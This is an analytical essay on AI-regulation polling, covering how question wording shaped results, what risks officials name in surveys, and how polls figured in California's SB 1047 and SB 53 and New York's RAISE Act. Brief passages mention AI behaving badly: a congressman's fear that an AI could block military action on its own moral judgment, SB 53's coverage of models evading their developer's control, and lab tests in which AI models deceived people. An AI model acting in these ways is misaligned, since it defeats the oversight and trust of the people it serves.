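Questions about which level of government should regulate AI have produced opposite results. In the Chamber's August 2024 poll, 51% of likely California voters thought policies for safe and responsible AI were best addressed at the federal level, and 25% chose the state level. A month later, in the joint poll with Ball, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% thought only the federal government should regulate AI.

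The Chamber's respondents had just read that a state law could lead to job losses in California, but the condition about Congress is probably just as important. Someone can think a national law would be best and still want California to act if Congress won't, so the two results don't show that people had no opinion.

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey offered this position directly. Half of voters said states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes legislation, 20% said states should be allowed to set their own rules, and 16% said states should not be allowed to regulate it. The institute adds the first two groups and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. Adding the first group to the third instead gives 66% whose answer implies that state authority should end, either now or once Congress acts.

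Other questions don't make respondents choose between state and federal regulation. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from a group that campaigns on children's media use, found that 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. In the same poll, 59% opposed a federal budget provision that would bar states from regulating AI for ten years. In Massachusetts, the public broadcaster GBH reported a poll in which most voters preferred the state to take the lead on safety standards instead of waiting for others to act (*Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations*, 2026). The word "waiting" makes the federal option sound like inaction, just as "patchwork" makes the state option sound disorderly.

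Support for rules therefore survives rewording better than any preference about who should write them. In the Chamber's poll, twice as many respondents wanted safety policy made in Washington as in Sacramento, the state capital, so opposing a state law doesn't necessarily mean opposing regulation.

### Hearing the arguments first

Researchers can also test support for oversight by having people consider a detailed case against it before they answer. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did this with 1,202 adults from opt-in panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025. The programme, based at the University of Maryland, gave them a briefing on AI, followed by proposals with arguments for and against. Experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed the material.

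One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass a test before general use. Respondents rated five arguments for it and five against. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each opposing argument convincing. After rating the arguments, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it.

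The opposing argument that convinced the most people (69%) was that federal bureaucrats could insert their own biases into the tests. Since 79% favoured testing, at least 48% of adults must have found this argument convincing and still favoured testing, which makes them ambivalent in Zaller and Feldman's sense. In the Program for Public Consultation's accompanying release, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), director Steven Kull describes the public as wary of government regulation but "more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI".

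The answer scale still affected the size of the majority. Before the final question, respondents rated how acceptable the proposal was from 0 to 10, with 5 labelled "just tolerable". Seventy percent chose above 5 and 15% chose 5. A question with only "favor" and "oppose" groups people who find the proposal barely tolerable with those who are enthusiastic about it.

The survey's results were also fairly stable over time. Support for testing was 81% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, and support for audits of programs already in use went from 77% to 78%. Support for a proposed treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision fell more, from 81% to 74%. Respondents gave their views only after reading the arguments, so the survey can't show how much the arguments changed their minds.

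America's New Majority Project, a polling group, asked the same question before and after participants considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The second time, 33% preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. The group calls this a 14% increase, presumably meaning 14 points. The argument, presented without a counterargument, moved a substantial minority, but support for maximum speed remained well short of a majority.

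Deliberative polls add discussion to the briefing. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. The control groups help researchers separate the effects of deliberation from those of events in the news. But with groups this small, chance alone could produce a difference of about nine points between the national groups and 18 between the Colorado ones.

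The Stanford participants discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that help make decisions about work, healthcare and housing. The law does not deal with generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The Maryland briefing described the fear that highly capable AI could become uncontrollable, but its proposals, apart from the weapons treaty, concerned automated decisions and deepfakes. Neither group was asked to weigh the arguments over a law like SB 1047. The nearest equivalent for rules aimed at catastrophe is still the single paragraph of arguments that the AI Policy Institute and Ball agreed on in 2024.

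## Which AI risks officials name when they are surveyed

Question format can affect how legislators who vote on laws like SB 1047 answer surveys, as it does for everyone else. Politicians are busy and few reply, and those who do may already be interested in AI. Most of the questions are about how to use or regulate AI, so the answers give limited evidence of which risks officials have in mind.

### Local officials

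The fullest evidence comes from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys officials, drew random samples of elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It collected 524 complete responses between 1 April and 29 May 2022 and 504 between 9 May and 20 June 2023, roughly six months before and after the release of ChatGPT.

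Officials judged how AI would affect their community and the country between 2025 and 2050. Majorities expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation, political polarisation and inequality. Majorities also expected it to weaken data security, harm jobs and threaten American democracy.

Hatz and colleagues did not ask about extinction or loss of control, and neither did Annenberg's survey of the public. The item closest to catastrophe in the survey of officials was the probability of war between great powers. Officials were especially uncertain about that, as they were about discrimination and the national economy. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so they might well have answered "don't know" to a question about extinction.

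Among other policies, officials favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair". Their support for it is weak evidence that they fear a catastrophe, as is the public's support for the safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll.

Support for government regulation rose significantly between the two waves, which used the same questions, and a majority of Republicans came to support it. The parties disagreed more about policies than about what AI was likely to do. CivicPulse had also surveyed 690 local officials about AI in October 2020, before ChatGPT. Horowitz and Kahn used that survey in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, but their study was about adopting the technology.

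### State legislators

In December 2021, Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff invited 7,355 state legislators to take an online survey. Only 129 offices took part, about 2%, though they came from 44 states. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all legislators. Their paper, *How New Issues Become Polarized*, reports that 73% chose a statement calling AI's social and ethical risks "a major concern" that efforts to innovate should take more seriously. The alternative statement called AI's benefits for innovation "tremendous" and said the risks would "not be too difficult to address".

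That forced choice favours concern. A legislator who thinks AI has both tremendous benefits and serious risks has to pick the first statement, because the second dismisses the risks. "Social and ethical risks" could also mean anything from an unfair loan decision to the end of humanity, so we can't tell from the 73% which risks the legislators had in mind.

Officials' support fell as the questions became more specific. Ninety-six percent supported the careful management of AI, which is hard to oppose. Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, and 64% would support legislation on privacy. Requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products was the closest of these proposals to a safety law, and only 45% would support it.

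Legislators also have tactical reasons for naming one risk over another. In 2019, Idaho considered a bill on algorithms that assess defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that these tools could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The bill's Republican sponsor then stressed that nobody could see how much weight a tool gave to each factor. Lawmakers dropped the requirement to show that the tools were free from bias, kept the transparency rules, and passed the bill unanimously. Jacobson and colleagues found the same pattern in Illinois and Colorado, where debates about racial equity divided the parties more than debates about transparency or privacy. Politicians in a hearing may therefore voice the version of a concern that is most likely to win votes.

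An anonymous survey removes some of the pressure on officials. The Gongwer-Werth Legislative Opinion Poll of 2 March 2026 included six questions about AI, and 40 members of Ohio's General Assembly responded. According to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026), most used AI in their work, but they were undecided about how to regulate it and who should.

### Congress and the British Parliament

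The newest poll of congressional staff also focuses on who should make the rules. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports a CNCT Capitol Pulse survey in which 57% of House and Senate aides supported a "reasonable combination" of federal and state regulation. The word "reasonable" makes that option more attractive. BriefGlance's *Congressional Aides Prefer Hybrid AI Regulation Over Federal Preemption*, a short summary of the survey, mentions concern in both parties about "black-box" algorithms and bias. How strongly this indicates salience depends on whether aides volunteered those concerns or picked them from a list.

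Survey respondents can report that an issue is important without expecting action on it. In Punchbowl News' *Canvass AI*, an earlier survey of Capitol Hill staff from the first half of 2024, most staff said their member of Congress thought it important to prioritise legislation to reduce AI's risks, but only 13% thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year. The same share thought a bill on banking for the marijuana industry was likely to pass. The importance ratings were also second-hand, because staff were reporting what they believed their employer thought.

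Members of Congress do raise severe risks when they can choose their own words. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Min, describes a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026 where each lawmaker aired worries about the technology. One was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another asked about pornographic images made from people's likenesses. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached its own conclusion about what was moral. This is a fear of losing control, even though the system in his example would prevent killing. The roundtable wasn't a survey, since the members heard one another's answers and had come to talk about AI.

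In Britain, YouGov has surveyed members of parliament (MPs) for Appraise, a network for people who work on AI policy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44% felt optimistic about AI and 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reports that in another Appraise survey, of just over 100 MPs, 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. Neither result shows whether MPs worry more about AI-generated content than about an AI catastrophe.

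A similar number of British lawmakers have backed the campaign group ControlAI's call for rules on advanced AI. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reports that they include members of both houses of parliament and the devolved legislatures. Unlike the MPs in YouGov's representative sample, ControlAI's supporters chose to sign, so their number is only a minimum for how many lawmakers agree. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said most lawmakers still had not heard about superintelligence and its dangers. The next survey of MPs could test this with a single awareness question.

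### The World Economic Forum's 33 risks

The World Economic Forum's annual survey includes people who aren't officials, but it clearly shows how a list can shape the apparent priorities of well-informed people. For the latest edition, the *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), more than 1,300 respondents assessed 33 global risks. They picked one top risk for 2026, and the Forum also ranked the risks by severity over two and ten years. The table gives the results for four technological risks.

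| Label in the survey | Top risk for 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th (7% chose it) | 2nd | 4th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th (4%) | 30th | 5th |
| Cyber insecurity | 9th (3%) | 6th | 8th |
| Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | Outside the top ten | 33rd | 25th |

AI rises further between the two-year and ten-year rankings than any other risk, from 30th of 33 to fifth. Campaigners and sceptics could therefore each truthfully cite a ranking that supports their view.

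More oddly, AI came eighth for 2026 but 30th over two years. The question format probably explains the difference. When people pick a single top risk, a small group with strong views can raise that risk's rank, and 4% of 1,300 is only about 50 people. A severity ranking also reflects the views of everyone who considers the risk minor. Respondents can't have expected the danger to fade quickly and then return, since they ranked AI so high over ten years.

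The labels don't make clear what those 50 people feared. The report's chapter on AI covers labour markets, societies and global security, so "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" includes both job losses and much more violent outcomes. None of the four labels separates loss of control from other harms. Misinformation and cyberattacks have their own items even when AI produces them, and a respondent who expects AI to start a war could choose "State-based armed conflict".

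How a survey groups risks also affects their ranking. Extreme weather, biodiversity loss and changes to Earth systems take the first three places in the ten-year ranking. If the survey combined them into one item and that item still ranked first, AI would move from fifth to third.

Changes to the labels make it harder to follow opinion over time. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) lists only two technological risks in the top ten for 2022, cyber insecurity, ranked seventh over two years, and "Adverse tech advances", ranked eighth over ten years. AI now has its own item, separate from other frontier technologies. Some of its apparent rise from eighth to fifth could be because it no longer shares a label with technologies that worry people less.

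*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses more precise labels. It lists "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" separately from "Loss of human agency and autonomy". But only 12 of the experts worked in government, so the study is more useful as a model for a survey of officials than as a substitute for one.

Researchers can also study the risks officials name in their own documents, where no pollster has chosen the options. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the risks named in reports by state AI committees with an academic catalogue of AI risks. Committee members negotiate the text and hear from witnesses, so the reports aren't statements of private opinion.

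### Stories, facts and clicks

In an experiment reported in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff tracked clicks on emails to measure legislators' engagement, instead of asking for their views. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and others described the think tank's background as a baseline. The researchers also varied whether the emails presented AI as an ethical issue or a matter of economic and technological competition.

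LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that stories engaged officials' offices about as well as expert information did, which surprised the researchers because AI is a technical subject. Ethical and competitive framings also engaged the offices equally well, regardless of party.

This test was much larger than most surveys of politicians, and more natural because the offices were dealing with ordinary email. But a click is weak evidence of concern. An aide may open a message about ethics to learn what the other side is saying, and may be the only person in the office who reads it. None of the emails framed AI as a catastrophic risk, so the experiment also doesn't show whether an email about extinction would have attracted more or fewer clicks than one about discrimination. A repeat of the experiment could easily add such an email.

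### What politicians think the public thinks

Even officials with no strong views on AI may respond to what they believe voters want, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) drew on 3,765 surveys of American politicians from 2012 and 2014. It compared politicians' guesses about how many of their constituents held particular positions on nine issues with estimates from a large public survey.

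Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans made the larger errors. On gun control, the overestimate exceeded 20 percentage points. Politicians had some sense of local differences, since those in more conservative districts generally gave more conservative estimates, but their estimates were too conservative almost everywhere.

Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians form their impressions of public opinion from the people who contact them. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office. If politicians judge opinion on AI the same way, the direction of their error will depend on who contacts them. A letter-writing campaign about superintelligence could make fear of it seem more common in a district than it is, while visits from technology companies could make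 it seem less common.

Later research supports a different explanation, that people assume others share their views. In the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, Alexander Furnas reports finding this *false consensus effect* among unelected officials, lobbyists and media figures, but less evidence of a general conservative bias. In *Understanding and reducing biases in elite beliefs about the electorate*, representatives who were encouraged not to project their own views onto voters overestimated support for their favoured policies less, but became no better at identifying which side had the majority.

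Giving politicians accurate polling may not do much to correct their perceptions of public opinion. In two field experiments, reported in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter invited legislative offices to look at data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% did so in the first and 2.3% in the second, and those who looked became no more accurate at judging those opinions.

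Broockman and Skovron's nine issues did not include AI, and their method would need a change to work for it. They measured officials' errors against survey estimates of public opinion, but polls on AI can differ from each other by more than the errors they found. If a California legislator had guessed in August 2024 that 40% of voters supported SB 1047, the guess would have been 37 points too low according to the poll for the bill's co-sponsor and 12 points too high according to the Chamber of Commerce's poll. To study AI, researchers would have to show officials an exact question, ask them to predict the public's answers, and put the same question to the public that month.

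The same survey could fill the other gaps. Officials would first answer an open question about what worries them most about AI. They would then rate the likelihood and severity of specific harms separately, and a random half would get a list that includes loss of control and extinction. Comparing the two halves would show whether those items changed how officials rated the other harms.

The main obstacle is the response rate. If only 129 legislators replied, as in Jacobson and colleagues' survey, the two halves of the sample would have to differ by about 17 percentage points before researchers could confidently rule out chance. With the 504 local officials in Hatz and colleagues' second wave, about nine points would be enough.

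## How AI polls have been used in lawmaking

Politicians have plenty of polls about AI, though they may still misjudge what voters think. Campaigners and business groups publish results showing support for or opposition to particular bills. It is hard to tell whether those results affect the law, because legislators seldom give all their reasons for a vote, and a popular bill can pass for reasons unrelated to its popularity. The scale below ranks evidence of influence from weakest to strongest.

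| Step | What the public record has to show | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy use | A campaigner, company or lobby group quotes the poll | Quoting a poll is cheap, and lawmakers may ignore it |
| Official citation | The poll appears in a bill analysis, a speech or a statement from a public office | Staff may add it to support a decision they have already made |
| Stated reason | A legislator or governor names the poll as a reason for a position | A popular reason can hide a private one |
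| Matching change | An official names the poll as a reason, and the text or the votes then move the way it favoured | Other pressures may have pushed in the same direction |

The scale covers only what people put on the record. If a senator read a poll in private and changed her vote without explanation, there would be no record of the poll's influence, so a low grade doesn't rule out influence. An amendment alone doesn't earn the top grade, since legislators change bills for many reasons.

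### The campaign over SB 1047

Supporters of SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic AI risks, timed their polls to upcoming legislative decisions. In May 2024, a David Binder Research survey for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm gave them general evidence of public demand. It found 77% support for the proposal, and 66% of likely voters said they did not trust AI companies to focus adequately on safety.

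In July, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, publicised the AI Policy Institute's first poll on the bill. Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) emphasises that 64% of respondents who worked in the tech industry supported the bill, which was useful against opponents who spoke for that industry. It also calls the result "broad and overwhelming support", which overstates a figure of 59%. The AI Policy Institute was already polling on whether the governor, Gavin Newsom, should veto the bill, and its *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reports that only 14% wanted him to.

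The AI Policy Institute's August poll is the clearest test of influence because the institute used it to ask for something specific. After Anthropic proposed changes to the bill, Daniel Colson, who runs the institute, said voters rejected ideas such as abolishing the planned Frontier Model Division, a state office that would oversee developers, and removing liability before any harm had occurred. He told policymakers to note an "undeniable public mandate" for the existing version.

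Lawmakers amended the bill anyway, addressing many of Anthropic's concerns. The version that reached Newsom still created a supervisory board but no longer included the Frontier Model Division. Where Anthropic's requests conflicted with the poll results, the company got much of what it wanted. This is only one case, and legislators had something to gain from compromising, since Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But it suggests that a favourable poll did not give the bill's supporters much bargaining power.

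The California Chamber of Commerce finished polling on 12 August and promoted the results just before the final floor votes. According to The American Prospect, it got the poll into Politico's California newsletter but published the full results only later, on the day the magazine was reporting the story. Until then, readers could learn that more voters opposed the bill than supported it, but not see the one-sided question voters had been asked.

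Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". He said it described a bill that nobody was proposing. His reply shows that a legislator noticed the poll, but because he rejected it, the poll counts only as an example of use in advocacy.

Neither side's polling is likely to have decided the floor votes. The Senate had already passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 to 15. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from Scott Wiener's office, quotes Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm as saying that the "vast majority of Californians support this bill" and that it was great to see lawmakers agree. This is at best a weak example of an official source citing public opinion, because Calvin was a lobbyist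 for a co-sponsor and gave no figure. Wiener's own comments in the release were about protecting the public and about safety commitments that companies had already made.

The legislature's own briefing papers relied on evidence other than polls. In the 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, staff supported the case for regulation with open letters from AI researchers and executives, including the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. They cited no opinion polls in that discussion or in the arguments they printed for and against the bill. They quoted the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm on public safety and national security but did not mention the 77% result from its survey.

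### The governor's veto

After the legislature passed the bill, the polling was aimed at Governor Newsom instead. Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor, released its national YouGov poll, and the AI Policy Institute published the survey it had written with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. A result that an opponent helped design is harder for a governor to dismiss. The institute said it had sought Ball's help after criticism of earlier polls.

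Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) mentions neither polls nor public opinion. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that rules for only the largest might give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but said that any state rules had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

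Newsom's failure to mention polls is weak evidence that they had no effect on him, because a governor has little reason to cite surveys showing that most voters disagree with him. But he also left out the Chamber's poll, which would have supported his decision. He could have cited it if he had thought public opinion was a respectable argument against the bill.

Economic Security California Action responded the same day with a press release titled *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, attributes the veto to industry pressure. The American Prospect reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist with personal ties to Newsom, and that the start-up investor Y Combinator lobbied formally in California for the first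 time. Eight Democratic members of Congress from the state also urged a veto.

This does not prove that lobbying caused the veto, since Newsom may have believed the objections he gave. The supporters' polls may have influenced press coverage, but they did not lead him to sign the bill.

### SB 53 and the expert report

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted leading figures in AI to help the state, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the resulting working group, which published its final report in June 2025. By then, Wiener was sponsoring a second bill, SB 53, and its drafts show how much the report influenced it.

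| Provision | April 2025 | July 2025, with committee amendments | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no longer for contractors |
| Published safety plans | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Independent audits | No | From 2030 | Dropped |
| Annual revenue above which the strictest rules apply | None | $100 million | $500 million |

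The April version of SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster (Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). By July, the bill also required developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill was meant to put the working group's recommendations into law. They also attributed several of the committee's own amendments, including the audits, to the group's report.

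In September, lawmakers cut the bill back. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes, which included dropping the audits and reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and says they were meant to address opponents' concerns. The 29-page analysis discusses the working group, an international scientific report and laboratory tests in which AI models deceived people, but it cites no opinion poll.

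The scale can also be applied to expert advice. The working group's report reached the top step because officials named it as their reason for adding provisions to the bill. Industry objections also reached the top step, because officials gave them as the reason for removing some of those provisions. Polls on SB 53 ranked lower, since the committee's analysis did not cite them.

Public opinion could still have mattered earlier. Newsom might have convened the experts partly because he expected criticism for vetoing a popular bill. His veto message doesn't support that explanation, but a governor would be unlikely to admit that motive. The final votes on SB 53 were again lopsided, 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

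### New York's RAISE Act

In New York, a pollster himself made the political case for a bill. Matthew Shelter of Beacon Research, which carried out the survey, wrote in *NEW POLL* (2025) that 84% of New Yorkers supported the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and 8% opposed it. He described the bill much as the co-sponsors of SB 1047 had described theirs, as a requirement to test for disasters such as disruption to the power grid. He called the result "not just a mandate for action" but "a political opportunity". In his headline, he also wrote that the approval rating of Governor Kathy Hochul, who would have to sign the bill, was surging.

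The article appeared on 9 June 2025, and the State Senate passed the bill three days later. This timing is poor evidence that the article influenced the vote, because a bill so close to a vote probably already had its supporters. In a New York State Senate (2025) press release on the day of the vote, the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, compared AI safeguards to seatbelts and said, without citing a survey, that New Yorkers wanted technology to make their lives better, not endanger them.

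Gounardes came closer to giving public opinion as a reason in a later statement on the New York State Senate's website. After citing warnings from experts and "the literal godfathers of AI", he said, "People want AI to make their lives better, not put it at risk," and added that this was exactly why he had introduced the bill. He was giving what the public wants as a reason for the law, but his claim isn't a poll result and would be true of almost any technology. The 84% figure therefore still counts as advocacy use.

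The sponsors also had arguments that were easier to document. When Newsom signed SB 53, Gounardes and the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, said that California had shown such safeguards to be "both necessary and possible" (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, 2025). Gounardes had already used Europe's AI rules in the same way. An example from another government addresses the worry that AI companies would find the rules unworkable or leave, which a poll can't do.

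Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. In their announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), the sponsors again base their case on a growing consensus among experts, and in the subheading they celebrate a win over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms".

Bores seems to have believed that the issue could win votes. Tech Brew (2025) reported in November that he was one of at least nine Democrats running for a congressional seat in Manhattan, and that he thought AI policy would help him stand out. In a crowded primary, an issue with low salience can still be worth campaigning on if enough voters remember the candidate for it.

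### The attempt to bar state laws

While California and New York were working on these bills, Congress considered a provision in a large 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI at all. MultiState's state policy newsletter *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* mentions last-minute dealmaking over a compromise version. The deal collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

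Common Sense Media, the children's media group, had campaigned against the ban using its poll, which showed that 59% of voters opposed it. The Senate also opposed the ban, but the size of the vote suggests that other factors mattered, since 59% opposition would not normally unite almost every senator from both parties. State politicians had reason to resist the ban regardless of public opinion, because it would have taken away some of their power. Since no senator named the poll as a reason, this case counts as advocacy use.

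Proposals to override state laws have returned since then. The AI Policy Institute designed its June 2026 survey around these proposals and other choices facing Congress, such as whether safety reviews of the most capable models should be voluntary or required. In the same survey, about two-thirds of voters in each party supported authorising the federal office that tests AI.

The report presents barring state laws as the least popular proposal it tested, with support from only 20% of Republicans. But a senator who wants a single national law could also cite the survey, by pointing to the voters who wanted state rules only until Congress acts. Matching survey questions to pending legislation makes a poll more useful to lawmakers on both sides.

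### What the pollsters hope to gain

The AI Policy Institute, which describes itself as a think tank that advocates oversight of AI to reduce catastrophic risks, has been unusually open about its strategy. It says the field needs an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion". It plans to use polling to establish itself as an expert on AI policy and so build relationships with lawmakers. It also expects the results to put pressure on politicians, who have an incentive to support slowing AI down if most voters do.

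Polls can influence lawmaking through pressure, which works only if politicians care about the results, or through expertise. For the second route, the institute only needs the poll to help it get a meeting, where its staff can explain what they think a bill should contain. Lawmakers might then adopt the institute's ideas without ever citing a poll. The scale would count this as expert advice and understate the polling's effect.

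The institute acknowledges that AI has been less salient than other political issues, which weakens the pressure route. Majority support gives politicians little incentive to act if few people will base their vote on the issue.

The institute publishes its questions, so critics can check whether its aim of shaping opinion has affected their wording. Industry groups also use polls to influence lawmakers. The Chamber did so over SB 1047, and Tech:NYC's *NEW POLL* (2024) promoted a state-backed AI computing centre in Buffalo. Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology industry, reported that 67% of 1,008 voters supported the centre and 16% opposed it. It published the result on Empire Report, the New York website that later carried Shelter's article on the RAISE Act.

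People can want their state both to invest in AI and to restrain it, so the two New York polls don't contradict each other. They show that either side of an argument about AI can usually find a proposal that most voters like. Legislators who receive both polls learn that each proposal is popular when its supporters describe it, but not which one voters would give up if they had to choose.

Lawmakers who read only a poll's summary may also believe a stronger claim than the data support. Rosenblatt, who ran the Chamber's poll, wrote that voters "express great concern" that SB 1047 could hamper innovation and harm jobs. None of the five questions in his memo asked whether voters had that concern. Rosenblatt had supplied that argument in the question about the bill, then reported it in the summary as an opinion that voters expressed.

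The supporters' memo has a milder version of the same fault. David Binder Research wrote that the "vast majority" considered AI safety rules "a very high priority" for the state. In the results, 86% called the rules an important priority, but only 61% called them very important.

### Which risks become law

If polls steered legislation, we would expect lawmakers to act first on the risks that people most often say worry them. The best comparison for SB 53 is the *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), for which YouGov surveyed 1,601 Californians between 27 June and 24 July 2025, while the bill was before the Assembly. Of the AI risks listed, respondents chose intrusion on privacy most often, with 72% putting it among those that concerned them most. Spam, misinformation and cybersecurity were also common concerns. Half expected AI to make the local job market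 worse within three years.

SB 53 addresses almost none of the public's leading worries. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Cybersecurity is the only clear overlap, and most people worried about it were probably thinking of stolen passwords, not attacks on that scale.

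Drafting by experts and advocates explains the law's subject better than polling does. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, helped write it. That 2024 bill covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and crimes by autonomous models, and SB 53 kept all three. Two of SB 53's sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 1047. The list of dangers therefore stayed much the same through a year of new polls, even though almost everything else about the legislation changed.

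The survey results do match the methods in SB 53. Klaus and colleagues found that Californians thought the government should require companies to test their most advanced systems and provide detailed plans for preventing harm. Significant majorities also supported protecting whistleblowers. The survey was published ten days after Newsom signed the bill, so its publication cannot have influenced the law. But earlier polls had found similar support for testing, and legislators may have felt safer following the experts because they expected few voters to object. Public opinion would then have allowed the law to pass without determining which risk it addressed.

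Advocates seem to have adapted their arguments to what the public finds believable. Calvin told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that people didn't have to accept "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" to support SB 1047, and talked instead about hackers, hostile states and biological weapons. His emphasis is consistent with polls in which more people worry about human misuse than about AI acting on its own. Both California bills still covered harm by models acting autonomously, so the campaign's emphasis changed more than the legislation did.

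SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are all about catastrophe, so looking only at them exaggerates how far lawmakers depart from public priorities. In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. The legislature's proposals that year covered deepfakes, election misinformation, privacy, critical infrastructure and disruption to jobs. Measured by the number of laws, California focused much more on familiar harms than on catastrophe.

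Legislators may have been following public concern, but that pattern could also arise because familiar harms have victims, existing agencies and established lobby groups. To separate these explanations, researchers could code every AI bill in several states by the risk it addresses, and record who drafted it and which surveys its sponsors had seen. If public concern matters, a rise in worry about a risk should lead to more bills on it, even in states where no advocacy group has supplied a draft.

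## How AI companies commission and cite polls

AI companies quote polls to support their political campaigns, as both sides did over SB 1047, and some commission surveys of their own. The clearest example of a company quoting polls this way is from 12 February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards and is distinct from the research firm Public First. Anthropic cited "recent polling" in which 69% of Americans thought the government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI", and said it agreed.

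Anthropic didn't name the pollster, but the number and wording match a question from the Quinnipiac University Poll. Between 3 and 7 April 2025, its interviewers phoned 1,562 adults and asked whether the government was "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not". Fifteen percent said it was, 69% said it was not, and 16% gave no opinion. The figure was ten months old by the time of the donation. When Quinnipiac repeated the question in March 2026, the share saying the government was not doing enough had risen to 74%, according to Courthouse News, so using the older figure did not help Anthropic's case.

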